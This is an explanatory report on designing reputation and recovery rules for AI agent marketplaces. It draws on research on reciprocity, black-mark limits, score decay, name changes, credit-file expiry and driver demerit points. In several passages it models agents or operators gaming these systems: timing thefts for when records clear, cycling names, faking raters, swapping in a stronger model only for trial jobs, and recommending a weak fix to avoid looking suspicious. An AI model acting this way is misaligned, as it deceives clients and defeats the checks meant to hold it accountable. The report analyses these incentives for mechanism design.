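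*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) finds that more elaborate rules can do better. If $l$ is large enough compared with $g$, or if $l$ is greater than $g$ and $g$ is small, cooperation can become almost universal even though records show only an agent's own actions. When $g$ is large, this requires agents with certain records to cooperate with everyone, including partners who will cheat them. These "supercooperators" prevent too many agents from falling into bad standing.

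### Punishing agents for refusing to deal with cheats

Under GrimK, agents get most of their marks for doing what the rule requires. With $K = 2$, an agent in good standing meets a bad partner in 35% of periods and gets a mark each time. Errors add a mark in only about 1.3% of periods.

Research on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, has produced several norms for judging a refusal to help. The table compares how three of them affect the acting agent's reputation.

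| What the agent does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses to help a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad agent | Good | No gain | Bad |
| Refuses to help a bad agent | Bad | No loss | Good |

Image scoring is the simplest reputation rule, but it gives agents no reason to treat bad partners differently from good ones, because refusing to help a bad partner damages an agent's own reputation as much as refusing to help a good one. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged actions roughly this way when researchers gave them only basic information about a game.

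Standing solves this problem but requires much more information. To decide whether an agent was right to refuse, an observer has to know whether the other agent was in good standing. That depends on how the other agent treated its partners and whether those partners were in good standing.

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) let norms compete in a simulation with 64 tribes of 64 members. Each tribe had one of 256 possible norms, which could take into account what a helper did and the reputations of both sides. Members copied successful strategies within their tribe, and tribes that lost conflicts moved towards the winner's norm. Across 500 runs for each value of help, stern judging was the most successful norm. It ignores the helper's previous reputation, so a bad agent can regain full standing with one correct act.

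Such quick forgiveness can still deter misconduct. An agent that gives and receives help equally often expects to need help once before its next chance to restore its standing. If it refuses to help a good agent, it saves the effort of helping once but loses the benefit of being helped once, which is worth more.

The auditor that needs 23 good marks before clients will hire it would recover much faster under this norm, but only if it got a chance to act. Everyone in the simulation regularly has a turn as the helper, whatever their reputation, but an auditor without clients doesn't get those turns.

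Stern judging also lets a bad agent recover by refusing to help another bad agent, which requires no sacrifice. On an open registry, an operator could create a fake agent, ruin its reputation for a few cents, and then have the real agent refuse to help it.

Clark and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that a record can provide enough context by including what an agent did and what its partner did to it, without tracing everyone's earlier partners. If good agents cooperate only with each other, a partner's defection is a sign that one of the two was in bad standing, so the agent's own defection was justified. When agents live long and errors are rare, such records can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, and bad agents have a reason to follow the rules because they can eventually return to good standing.

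Some marketplaces already offer part of this information. Airbnb users can read the feedback a partner has left about its own past partners, but eBay and Amazon don't show how a user's past partners behaved. When two agents trade, a useful record would show whether the other side had paid or done its share of the work.

### When observers disagree

The tribes in the stern-judging simulation had public reputations, so everyone in a tribe had the same opinion of each member. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when each agent keeps its own list of who is good and bad. It tests eight norms, including stern judging, that earlier research had found to sustain cooperation when reputations are public.

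In one simulation, a third of the agents followed one of these norms, called L1, a third always helped and a third never did. Observers misread 5% of the actions they saw. Followers of L1 came to regard one another as bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate. When two observers disagree about an agent, they also disagree about whether others were right to refuse it help, so one error leads to more.

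Schmid and colleagues tried two kinds of forgiveness. With **assessment generosity**, an observer sometimes records a good opinion where the norm calls for a bad one. With **action generosity**, an agent keeps its bad opinion of another agent but sometimes helps it anyway.

Assessment generosity made matters worse. With a 5% chance of it, L1's followers regarded one another as bad 12.5% of the time. They also regarded the agents that never helped as good 13.9% of the time, up from 7.5%. An observer that has privately forgiven a cheat will think badly of others who still refuse to help the cheat. Action generosity doesn't cause this disagreement, because every observer can see the help. It slightly reduced the share of bad opinions among L1's followers, to 10.9%.

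But generous agents also help cheats. When agents could copy more successful strategies, never helping prevailed 65.8% of the time against L1 without generosity, 67.0% with action generosity, and 78.6% with assessment generosity. Only one of the eight norms, L7, benefited from action generosity, and it did best when agents forgave about 8% of the time. Even then, the population usually ended up refusing all help. Stern judging, which did best when reputations were public, produced no lasting cooperation here, with or without generosity.

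Generosity can help under simpler norms. Under image scoring, a forgiving agent gives up some of its own payoff when it helps, but helping always improves its reputation. Under the more complex norms, it may also lose its reputation, because others think it helped someone undeserving. Another possible remedy is to use finer grades than good and bad, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes.

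Clients who read the same public registry can still form different opinions of an agent. ERC-8004 lets each client choose its own scoring rule, so one may count an old complaint that another ignores. If agents also judge each other for dealing with disreputable partners, these differences could spread as they do in the simulations. If a market is meant to be lenient, the leniency should therefore be built into a shared scoring rule rather than left to each client.

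### Counting complaints

A client that refuses to hire an agent usually gets no mark for it. Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser (2010) study this one-sided case in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*. Clients see how many "black marks" (recorded betrayals) an agent has and stop hiring it when it reaches a certain number.

If the agent does a job honestly, it and its client both gain 1. If it cheats, the client loses 1 and the agent gains $1+x$. The temptation $x$ varies from job to job, and only the agent knows it. For example, an auditing agent might find one program quick to check and another likely to use up a week's computing budget.

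In one example, $x$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, an agent lasts 20 periods on average, and clients detect every betrayal. The highest limit clients can sensibly set is four marks. The table compares this with a limit of one.

| | Limit of one mark | Limit of four marks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheating with no marks | 4% | 45% |
| Chance with one mark | – | 38% |
| Chance with two marks | – | 28% |
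| Chance with three marks | – | 4% |
| Agents past the limit at any time | 41% | 27% |
| Average payoff to a client per period | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Expected lifetime payoff to a new agent | 20 | 60 |

Under the higher limit, agents behave better as their marks accumulate, because each mark hurts them more than the one before. Agents prefer this limit, since it lets them take the most tempting opportunities and stay in business. Clients prefer the limit of one, although it excludes more agents.

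Aperjis and colleagues prove that clients never prefer a higher limit on bad marks than agents do, but the best limit for clients can be more than one. When the largest possible temptation is 30, clients do best with a limit of three. When it is 1,000, clients and agents both prefer three, the highest limit that can work in that case.

Giving agents past the limit an occasional chance can help agents but hurt clients. Suppose that in the first example, clients hire agents with four marks 15% of the time and exclude them completely after a fifth. A new agent's expected lifetime payoff rises from 60 to 65. But agents with three marks now have less to lose from a fourth, so they cheat on 19% of jobs instead of 4%, and the average client's payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.15.

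Aperjis and colleagues show that knowing how many jobs an agent has done doesn't raise the highest limit on marks that clients can use, provided they always hire or always refuse an agent with a given record. If the limit kept rising with the number of jobs, a single mark would eventually matter so little that the agent would cheat too often. But a limit that stops rising is hard on a busy honest agent, which at an error rate of 1% collects an average of four undeserved marks in 400 jobs. Letting old marks fade is one way to allow for this.

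The model assumes that all agents have the same character and abilities, so bad marks don't help clients identify worse agents. Cabral and Hortacsu found that later negative ratings on eBay arrived faster than the first, whereas the model predicts that they arrive more slowly. eBay sellers differ from one another, and no fixed number of complaints ended their sales. The predicted improvement is more likely in a market with a firm limit on bad marks and agents of similar quality.

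### When good work looks bad

An agent close to the limit behaves well in this model because good work protects its record. If good work can look suspicious, the fear of another bad mark can make an honest agent behave worse.

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that concern for reputation can destroy all the gains from trade. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) explains this using the example of a car mechanic. Half the cars that come in need a new engine and half need a tune-up, but only the mechanic can tell which. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic chose, but not whether they were right. An honest mechanic wants each car to get the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine.

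Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer, the wrong one costs 3, and customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. The market then unravels as follows:

1. Customers come only if they expect an honest mechanic to choose the right repair most of the time.
2. An honest mechanic will sometimes replace several engines in a row by chance. Each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. After seven in a row, customers think this more likely than not and stay away for good.
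3. After six in a row, an honest mechanic is therefore tempted to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs an engine.
4. Customers can foresee this, so they already stay away after six. The mechanic then has the same temptation after five, and so on.

As the mechanic becomes more patient, the average payoff per period tends to zero. If customers were certain the mechanic was honest, the mechanic could choose the right repair every time and keep their business.

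A security auditor could face the same problem. Some programs have flaws that require an expensive rewrite, but an auditor that often recommends one may look as if it is inventing work. If a few more of these recommendations would drive away its clients, it might recommend a minor fix that leaves the flaw in place.

Ely and colleagues identify two main conditions for this result. Clients must be able to decline to hire the agent, which hides what it would have done. And every kind of conduct that makes clients want to hire must carry some risk of looking bad. Showing later clients how earlier jobs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. The result can fail if clients think it likely enough that the agent is committed to honest work.

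Ely and Välimäki show that clients can also avoid these losses when all parties have long-run objectives. A client that expects to need many audits can keep an auditor after a suspicious run of reports and benefit from what it learns. But *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) finds that reputational incentives can be too strong even when one client deals repeatedly with an expert.

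Forgetting old evidence doesn't automatically help. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, if customers see a long stretch of recent history, the market still fails, because earlier refusals to hire lead to more refusals. If they see only a short stretch, the market survives, but they learn too little from the record for it to affect their decisions.

### Apologies and refunds

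A market can let an agent make up for a particular failure instead of changing how many bad marks it tolerates. *In praise of forgiveness* (Vasalou, Hopfensitz and Pitt, 2008) addresses ways to repair trust after breakdowns in one-off online interactions, where a victim may never meet the offender again and so can't wait to see whether it improves. Vasalou argues in *The role of emotions in online social dilemmas* that earlier research concentrated on preventing breaches of trust and neglected people's emotional responses to them.

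In an experiment in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, apologies and simple explanations helped somewhat after one side had broken off cooperation, but substantive amends worked significantly better. In short interactions, admitting the breach worked better than denying it.

Apologies probably deserve even less weight when they come from a language-model agent, which can write thousands of them at almost no cost. A refund costs the agent's operator money and compensates the client, so a market could agree not to count a failure against an agent that admits it and pays the client back.

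The payment has to be large enough to remove the incentive to cheat, though. Suppose an audit sells for $20 and careful work costs the agent $8, so a careless agent saves $8 per job. If clients notice one careless job in four and the agent refunds the price only then, refunds cost it just $5 per careless job on average. To cancel the savings, the agent would have to pay at least $32 each time a client caught it, and an honest agent would owe the same amount after an unavoidable mistake.

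## Decay, expiry and fresh starts: which recovery rules keep cooperation stable

A refund can settle one failure, but most failures stay on the record, and a market needs a rule for how long they count. The auditing agent with two good marks and ten bad ones needs 23 more good marks to get back to 0.7 because its bad marks never lose weight. A more forgiving rule would shorten its recovery, but it would also reduce the penalty of a bad mark for agents that still have good scores.

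Designers have at least five rules to choose from:

1. A permanent record counts every mark equally, forever.
2. A sliding window counts only the latest marks, such as the last ten.
3. Decay with time reduces the weight of a mark as it gets older, whether or not the agent is working.
4. Averaging with each job moves the score part of the way towards the latest result, so old marks fade only when new ones arrive.
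5. A full reset deletes the record, and the agent starts again at the entry score.

We can compare these rules by how much an agent with the lowest reputation score gains from one good job and how much an agent with the highest score loses from one bad job.

### What one job is worth under each rule

For averaging with each job, the new score is

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{old}} + \lambda r,$$

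where the result $r$ is 1 for a good job and 0 for a bad one, and $\lambda$ sets the speed. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent at 0.1 rises to 0.19 after one good job and needs 11 to reach 0.7. An agent at 1 falls to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 after three bad jobs, and only a fourth takes it below 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the first agent needs four good jobs, and the second can afford one bad one.

The table compares the rules for two agents that have each done 100 jobs. One did every tenth job well and has a score of 0.1, while the other did them all well and has a score of 1. In the row for decay with time, marks lose half their weight every 30 days and each agent does one job every three days.

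| Rule | Gain from one good job at 0.1 | Cost of one bad job at 1 | Good jobs needed to reach 0.7 | Bad jobs an agent at 1 can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent record | 0.009 | 0.010 | 200 | 42 |
| Sliding window of ten jobs | Up to 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 or 7 | 3 |
| Decay with time | 0.06 | 0.07 | 16 | 5 |
| Averaging, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.09 | 0.10 | 11 | 3 |
| Averaging, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.27 | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
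| Full reset due tomorrow | Nothing that lasts | Nothing that lasts | 2, after the reset | – |

Permanent records work badly once they are long, because one more job barely changes an agent's reputation. A low-rated agent gains almost nothing by doing a job well, and a high-rated agent loses almost nothing by doing one badly.

When ratings decay with time, the effect of a bad job depends on how busy the agent is. It lowers the score by 0.5 for an agent that does one job a month, but by only 0.002 for one that does ten a day, because hundreds of other recent jobs count nearly as much. This rule therefore deters the busiest agents least, although they can harm the most clients.

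A bad job lowers a perfect score by 0.1 under both the window and the slower average, but recovery is faster under the window because it drops old marks completely. This difference can determine whether an agent tries to recover. Under the earlier assumptions, a free audit costs the agent 0.4 and regular work then earns 0.6 a period, so working for free to regain clients is worthwhile if it takes at most eight audits. An agent at 0.1 would make the effort under the window or the faster average, but not under the slower average, where its trust is exhausted.

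The allowance in the last column also renews. Suppose clients detect every bad job but check only whether a score is at least 0.7. An agent can then do every fourth job badly forever without losing a client if $\lambda = 0.1$, or three in every ten with the window. With $\lambda = 0.3$, any bad job after the first takes the agent's score below 0.7, and it usually needs one free audit to recover. That costs the agent 0.9 in discounted income, so care is worthwhile if clients detect at least 44% of careless jobs.

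Fast averaging is harsh on honest agents when ratings are unreliable. If one in ten careful jobs gets a bad mark, an honest agent with $\lambda = 0.3$ has a score below 0.7 at least a tenth of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it usually takes three or four bad marks in quick succession to bring the score below 0.7.

### Recovering by waiting and recovering by conduct

Under a permanent record, a window or an average, an agent's score changes only when it does a job. Decay with time can also change the score of an agent that does nothing. Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use such a rule in a design from November 2026. Their system decides which of two agents to believe when they write contradictory facts into a shared memory. An agent's trust is the share of its past claims that turned out correct, with a neutral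 0.5 for an agent that has made none. While the agent is idle, its trust drifts back towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days:

$$T_{\text{now}} = 0.5 + (T_{\text{last}} - 0.5)\times 2^{-t/30},$$

where $t$ is the number of idle days. An agent at 0.1 reaches 0.3 after 30 days and 0.4 after 60.

This affects which claims the system accepts. It scores conflicting claims by giving equal weight to recency, strength of evidence and the agent's trust score in that field, and it keeps both claims if their totals differ by less than 0.05. An agent with a trust score of 0.1 would lose to a newcomer whose claim is equally recent and well supported, because the totals differ by 0.13. After 60 idle days, they would differ by only 0.03, so the system would keep both claims.

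But waiting never raises an agent's score above 0.5. In a market where clients hire nobody below 0.7, the agent would still have no work, just like a newcomer. The same drift lowers a good agent's score from 0.9 to 0.6 in 60 days, so an agent that prepares tax returns once a year would lose its reputation every summer.

An idle agent provides no new evidence about itself, so it makes sense to forgive its bad marks only if their cause has probably gone.

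Having to wait for a bad mark to expire is a small penalty for software. A person loses that time for good, but an operator can leave one name idle and work under another. With three names, the operator could use each for a month and rest it for two. Where new names are free, the operator can replace a marked name instead of waiting for it to recover.

Recovery by conduct gives clients evidence, but an agent that nobody hires can't produce any unless it works for free or somebody observes it anyway. Combining recovery by conduct with recovery over time can therefore succeed where either would fail alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent that starts at 0.1 needs 11 good jobs to reach 0.7, but only seven if it first sits idle for 60 days. That reduction makes free audits worth doing.

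A market can also decay the marks instead of the score. If the auditor's two good marks and ten bad ones lose half their weight every 30 days, its score under the simple formula rises only from 0.21 to 0.30 in 60 days. But it then needs seven new good marks instead of 23, because the old marks count for less.

The design in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to an agent's recent behaviour and excludes dishonest agents from future work. It does not specify a half-life for this weighting or a way for excluded agents to return.

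### When a better fresh start helps

An operator that can take a new name can fully reset its reputation without anyone's permission. *Incentives and Reputation when Names can be Replaced* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) examines whether such resets always do harm. It cites research showing that about one in ten listed US companies switched to an unrelated name between 1980 and 2000, often after their reputations had suffered.

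In their model, a firm is either competent or inept, and its reputation is the probability customers assign to its being competent. A competent firm can pay for high effort, which makes good results more likely. Everyone sees the results, and customers pay more to a firm with a better reputation. In each period, a new owner may take over a firm without customers noticing. Changing names is free and every new name starts with the same reputation, so a firm changes its name whenever its reputation is below that level.

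Vial and Zurita prove that in markets where firms can freely change their names, a better starting reputation for new names makes effort less valuable to firms that keep their old ones.

A new name can give a firm with a very bad reputation more reason to make an effort. When customers are almost certain that a firm is inept, they put a good result down to luck, so effort hardly improves its reputation. Customers may be less certain about a firm with a new name, so its results affect their opinion more.

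In the paper's main example, a new owner takes over in one period out of five, and one new owner in ten is competent. The lowest possible reputation is 0.02. Suppose high effort makes a good result three times as likely, and low effort makes a bad result three times as likely. A firm that keeps its name at 0.02 would move to 0.07 after a good result and 0.03 after a bad one. If the entry reputation is 0.1, the firm takes a new name and starts at 0.1 instead. It then moves to 0.22 after a good result, and after a bad one it changes its name again and stays at 0.1. The gap in reputation between a good and a bad result is therefore 0.12 instead of 0.04, about three times as large.

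For a suitable cost of effort, raising the entry reputation from 0.02 to 0.1 makes effort worthwhile for competent firms at every reputation, including the lowest, where they would not have tried before. Raising it to 0.4 does harm, because no firm with a reputation below 0.5 then finds effort worthwhile. A bad result that would have taken a firm from 0.4 to 0.17 no longer hurts it, because it can return to 0.4 under a new name.

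In a second example, new owners are competent half the time. Customers therefore see a fair chance that even a firm with a bad reputation has improved, and incentives are weakest for firms with the best reputations. Raising the entry reputation from 0.1 to 0.2 helps firms at the bottom but weakens incentives at the top even further. A better fresh start thus helps only if bad reputations are hard to repair, the entry reputation stays low, and the cost of effort is neither very low nor very high.

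Customers in this model judge a new name by the firms likely to be using it, whatever entry score the registry displays. Suppose that in one period firms drop 100 names with an average reputation of 0.04, and six competent newcomers replace inept firms that leave the market. About ten of the 100 new names belong to competent firms, so the entry reputation is 0.1. If no competent newcomers arrive, the entry reputation falls to the minimum and a new name is worthless. Firms with bad records can get a fresh start only if customers cannot tell them from competent newcomers, who receive lower prices as a result.

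The firms in this model always find customers at some price, so their results stay visible even when their reputations are at their lowest. An agent in Levine's trap has no customers, and taking a new name helps it only if clients will try newcomers.

### Bankruptcies that disappear from credit files

Credit files provide evidence of what happens when a bad mark expires. US law requires credit bureaus to remove a personal bankruptcy after ten years. Because the removal date is fixed in advance, a sudden change in lenders' offers at that point is unlikely to come from a change in the borrower.

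In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, Musto (2004) followed about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on file and 20,000 without one. Removing the bankruptcy record mainly helped people whose files showed that they had behaved well while waiting for it to expire. Those with scores between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population, which is high for a former bankrupt, overtook another 19% of the population on average, and their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. Hardly anything changed for people with the lowest scores.

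The gain disappeared within a year of the removal in a second set of data with monthly records, and after 18 months scores were lower than the original ones predicted. Only 96 people in this group lost a bankruptcy mark, so these estimates are rough. Results for the larger group were similar. By late 1997, people whose bankruptcies had expired owed about $8,200 more than their earlier scores and debts predicted, and they were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concludes that lenders who no longer knew about the bankruptcies had lent these people too much.

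Elul and Gottardi (2014) argue in *Bankruptcy* that forgetting defaults can be worthwhile even if it leads to more of them. In their model, entrepreneurs borrow repeatedly to finance projects. Safe entrepreneurs always succeed, while risky ones succeed more often if they make an effort. After a default, lenders conclude that the borrower is risky and stop lending.

If a credit bureau erases some defaults from its records, borrowers have less reason to avoid a first one. But those who have already defaulted can borrow again, at a lower interest rate, and now have a reputation to protect. The gain can outweigh the loss if effort isn't too burdensome and there aren't too many risky borrowers. Erasing every default is best only when effort is very little burden. In an earlier summary of *Bankruptcy*, borrowers must also be patient enough.

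The model and the data are compatible, because Musto measured debts and missed payments but not what people gained from having credit again. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten* (2012) examines a change in how long Swedish credit bureaus kept bad marks. Keeping them longer reduced defaults, but under both rules fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of the removal. Perhaps most had never been especially risky, or perhaps the clean file gave them a reason to be careful. In *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022), Jansen, Nagel and colleagues estimate that removing bad marks benefits former bankrupts substantially but reduces total welfare modestly.

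A bad mark also matters only in the areas where it predicts how someone will do. *Bad Credit, No Problem* finds that removing a bankruptcy from people's records raised their credit limits and borrowing but had no effect on their employment or earnings. The hidden bankruptcies predicted trouble with credit, but not how people would do at work. Jlassi and colleagues separate trust by field for a similar reason, so an agent with a bad record in medicine starts at a neutral 0.5 in programming.

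Elul and Gottardi point out that no lender would willingly ignore useful information, so forgetting requires a law. When AI agents' records are kept on a public blockchain, old marks remain readable, so an expiry rule works only to the extent that clients believe those marks have become uninformative.

### Drivers near the limit

Traffic law offers evidence about people who are close to exclusion. In Quebec, a driver gets demerit points for each offence and loses their licence on reaching a limit. The limit was 12 points until 1990 and 15 afterwards. The points for each offence expire after two years. Spain instead cancels all of a driver's points after two years without an offence, and France uses both methods.

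*Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) models a driver who weighs the effort of driving carefully against the risk of losing the licence. Effort jumps after each offence because the driver is now closer to the point limit, then fades as the old points near expiry, since another offence would soon matter less.

Spain's rule should produce the opposite pattern in the second year. A driver with ten points and 23 clean months is one month away from having all ten cancelled, and any offence restarts the two years. An equivalent rule for agents would cancel all of an agent's bad marks after, say, 20 good jobs in a row, so the agent would have more to lose from a bad job the closer it got to the twentieth.

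Pinquet and colleagues tested their model on the records of about 41,000 Quebec drivers from 1985 to 1992. Worse drivers tend to accumulate more points, and up to seven points this outweighed the effect of the threat. Drivers with seven points committed offences 2.65 times as often as those with none, after allowing for age, sex and other factors. Beyond seven, the risk fell, and a driver who went from seven points to nine had a 19% lower risk of another offence. The effect of the threat itself was probably larger, since drivers with more points tend to be worse drivers.

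Only 1.4% of drivers had more than seven points, and the authority sends drivers a warning when they pass that level, which may explain part of the change. The results for accidents are also weaker, since the estimated risk kept rising up to ten points. Some drivers may have become better at spotting speed cameras, and agents near a limit could similarly learn to satisfy whoever rates them without doing better work. It is also unclear from the data whether effort fades as points near expiry, because drivers who go a long time without an offence tend to be safer.

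In December 1992, Quebec began charging drivers an insurance premium every two years based on their demerit points since the last payment. After each payment, the count went back to zero for insurance purposes. Conduct just before a reset still mattered because drivers paid for their points before they were cleared. A marketplace could likewise charge an operator for an agent's bad marks before deleting them.

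The amounts created odd incentives, however. Drivers with up to three points paid 50 Canadian dollars, and those with four to seven paid 100. On the last day before payment, another offence would cost a driver with two points an average of $48, but a driver with four points only $3, because few offences carry enough points to move that driver to the next step. When clients compare a score with a threshold, there are similarly ranges of the score where another offence has little effect.

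Offences fell by about 15% after the reform, but Pinquet and colleagues had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. They found no significant sign that drivers responded to the steps, possibly because few drivers knew their exact position. An operator's software could work out its position instantly, so a marketplace that copies such a scheme should avoid large steps.

### Short records and cycles of trust

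If bad marks disappear quickly enough, an agent may plan to misbehave repeatedly. In *Limited Records and Reputation*, Liu and Skrzypacz study a long-lived player that deals with a series of short-lived players, each of whom sees only its last few actions. Elul and Gottardi summarise this line of work as showing that the long-lived player behaves well until its reputation reaches the maximum, exploits that reputation, and then starts rebuilding it. Pei notes that the short-lived players' behaviour depends only on how long ago the last bad action they can see took place.

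The purchasing agent from earlier keeps 5% of its clients' money as a fee and can steal half. Suppose clients see only the last four months of its record. They entrust it with $20,000 in the month after a theft and add $20,000 for each further month of good conduct. By the fifth month, the theft is no longer visible and the agent handles $100,000. If it steals then, it has made $10,000 in fees and $50,000 from the theft over five months, an average of $12,000 a month. An agent that honestly handled $100,000 every month would make $5,000 a month.

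Clients who can still see the theft are fairly safe. They know what kind of agent they are dealing with, but they also know that it earns more by waiting until the theft drops out of view. If it stole every month, starting right after a theft, it would make only $10,000 a month. The victim is the first client whose view of the record no longer includes the theft, and who therefore can't tell this agent from an honest one. *Limited Records Reputation Bubbles* calls the general pattern a bubble, in which informed buyers profit from rising trust at the expense of the uninformed buyers who follow them.

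Lengthening the record makes the cycle less profitable because the agent spends more time on small amounts between thefts. In this example, if trust still grows in equal steps to $100,000, honesty earns more only if the build-up takes more than 19 months. This assumes that the agent values each month's income equally and keeps its name after a theft. A less patient agent would need an even longer record to stay honest.

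Short records do give an agent a continuing reason to behave honestly. The agent in the example serves its clients honestly in four months out of five, whereas an agent with a permanent record has no reason to do so once clients have discovered its misconduct. Occasional lapses may therefore be tolerable when jobs are small and similar in value, so that the agent can't save its misconduct for a much more valuable one.

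### Choosing a recovery rule

| Rule | Conditions that suit it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent record | Ability or honesty rarely changes, and a single offence can do great harm | A long record makes each new job nearly irrelevant |
| Sliding window | Agents do many small jobs of similar value | Agents can time a large theft for when their record is clean |
| Decay with time | Operators often replace models, and new names are costly | Idle names recover without improving, and idle good agents lose their scores |
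| Averaging with each job | Even low-scoring agents get work, and clients can judge it soon after delivery | Agents without clients can't recover |
| Full reset | The cause of the bad marks has gone, and someone has checked this | Agents misbehave just before it, unless they have to settle their old marks first |

When reputation is a running average of ratings, the reliability of those ratings should determine how quickly the average changes. A weather service whose answers clients can check the next morning could use $\lambda = 0.3$. A security auditor needs slower averaging, because clients often misjudge its reports and find the real flaws months later, when a fast average would give the audit almost no weight. It may also need a way to correct old marks when a flaw comes to light.

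A market can keep different offences on record for different lengths of time. Late deliveries and failed jobs could fade within months, so that a capable agent with a bad start has a reason to improve. A proven theft should stay on the operator's record for longer than it takes to rebuild enough trust to steal again, and it shouldn't fade just because the agent has been idle.

How far a recovery rule restores an agent's reputation matters as well as how fast. If the rule restores it to a newcomer's level, and clients give newcomers small jobs, the agent can earn the rest through its work. Restoring the agent directly to good standing would recreate the problem in Vial and Zurita's example with an entry reputation of 0.4.

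Quebec lets suspended drivers start again with no demerit points, but only after a waiting period and a new exam, which a quarter of them fail at the first attempt. The exam gives the authority evidence about drivers who had no lawful way to show improvement while suspended.

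## Stakes, audits and trial jobs for agents that a score no longer disciplines

Quebec's exam lets suspended drivers show that they have improved before they drive again. An agent market can do something similar with trial jobs, which are small tasks it gives to agents despite their scores.

Trial jobs help when an agent would otherwise need too many good marks to recover its reputation, or when nobody would notice its good work. They don't help with an agent that is about to be shut down, or with an operator that has no assets to lose. Those cases need escrow, stakes, insurance or liability.

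### Sending some work to low-rated agents

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents look up ratings before they use a tool or another agent, and leave their own afterwards. Cairn halves the weight of old evidence every three days and pulls scores that rest on few ratings towards 0.5.

In a simulation, agents repeatedly chose another agent, asked it a question and rated the answer. Some were "persistent liars", whose answers were always wrong. The table shows how well Cairn identified them, averaged over 100 runs. F1 combines the share of liars that Cairn flagged with the share of flagged agents that were liars, and a perfect score is 1.

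| How agents chose whom to ask | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring scores | 1.00 |
| With probability proportional to the score | 0.94 |
| Only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and enough evidence behind it | 0.07 |

The cut-off did badly because agents that fell below it stopped getting ratings. Under the simulation's settings, an agent whose only rating is the worst possible has a score of 0.47, which is below the cut-off. Nobody who applies the cut-off will ask that agent again, so nobody learns whether it always gives wrong answers or did so once. When agents choose in proportion to scores, an agent at 0.1 still gets a ninth as many requests as one at 0.9, and each request adds a rating.

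Liars got little work under the cut-off, so the low F1 doesn't mean they did much damage. The simulated agents never changed their conduct in response to their scores, so these results don't show whether scores deter lying. Choosing agents in proportion to their scores looks like a good compromise, because it identifies liars almost as well as random choice does and still sends most of the work to better agents.

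Chard and colleagues also simulated slanderers, which gave every other agent the worst rating. Cairn wrongly flagged almost no honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but nearly all of them as slanderers approached half of all raters. A market that relies on trial jobs therefore has to control who can rate those jobs. Otherwise, an operator can have fake clients give its own agent trial jobs and praise the results.

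An idle agent's Cairn score drifts back towards 0.5, as in Jlassi and colleagues' design. With two good marks and ten bad ones, the auditing agent would have a score of 0.30, which would rise to 0.47 after nine idle days, but waiting alone would never get it past the cut-off. A client that had saved the old score would keep seeing 0.30 until somebody rated the agent again, when the whole change would appear at once. Chard and colleagues therefore advise clients to look up a score again before acting on it.

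### A probation scheme for the auditing agent

Suppose a market offers trial audits to excluded agents and restores an agent to good standing after $n$ passes. An agent gets a trial in a share $t$ of periods, but can't tell which ones, so its operator has to reserve computing capacity in every period at the usual cost of $c = 0.4$. Trials are unpaid, and an agent passes if and only if its work is careful.

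The chance that the agent survives long enough to pass its next trial is

$$P = \frac{\delta t}{1-\delta+\delta t},$$

which is Levine's expression with trials in place of chance observation. Trying to recover is worthwhile if $P^n > c$. With $\delta = 0.9$, this gives the following minimum frequencies.

| Passes required | Share of periods that must bring a trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 19% |
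| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 92% |
| 9 | Not worthwhile even with a trial in every period |

Under the simple formula, the auditor needed 23 good marks. No number of trials would make earning them worthwhile, so the market has to let a few passed trials outweigh the old bad marks.

Announcing trials makes them much more effective. If the operator knows which periods will have a trial, it can pay for capacity only in those periods, and three passes are worth the effort even if a trial happens only once in about 19 periods. However, the operator could also rent a better model for the day of the trial and return to the weak one afterwards. Surprise trials prevent this but must be held far more often.

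Frequent trial jobs can weaken the incentive to work carefully, because agents in good standing have less to lose from a bad mark if they can easily return. When exclusion is permanent, agents have reason to work carefully if clients detect about one careless job in 13. If excluded agents get a trial in every period and can return after passing three, clients have to detect one in six. If trials are offered in only half of all periods, detecting one in ten is enough.

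The market should also pay for a trial only if the agent passes it. If a single pass restores an agent and the market pays the full price whatever the result, an operator that gets trials in more than 51% of periods earns more by failing every trial than by recovering.

### What trials cost

Suppose a careful audit of an ordinary program leaves a client $20 better off and a careless one leaves it $80 worse off. Of 100 agents that complete the scheme, 40 pass three trials each and 60 fail their first. Clients gain $2,400 from the 120 careful audits and lose $4,800 from the 60 careless ones, so the scheme costs them $2,400 overall.

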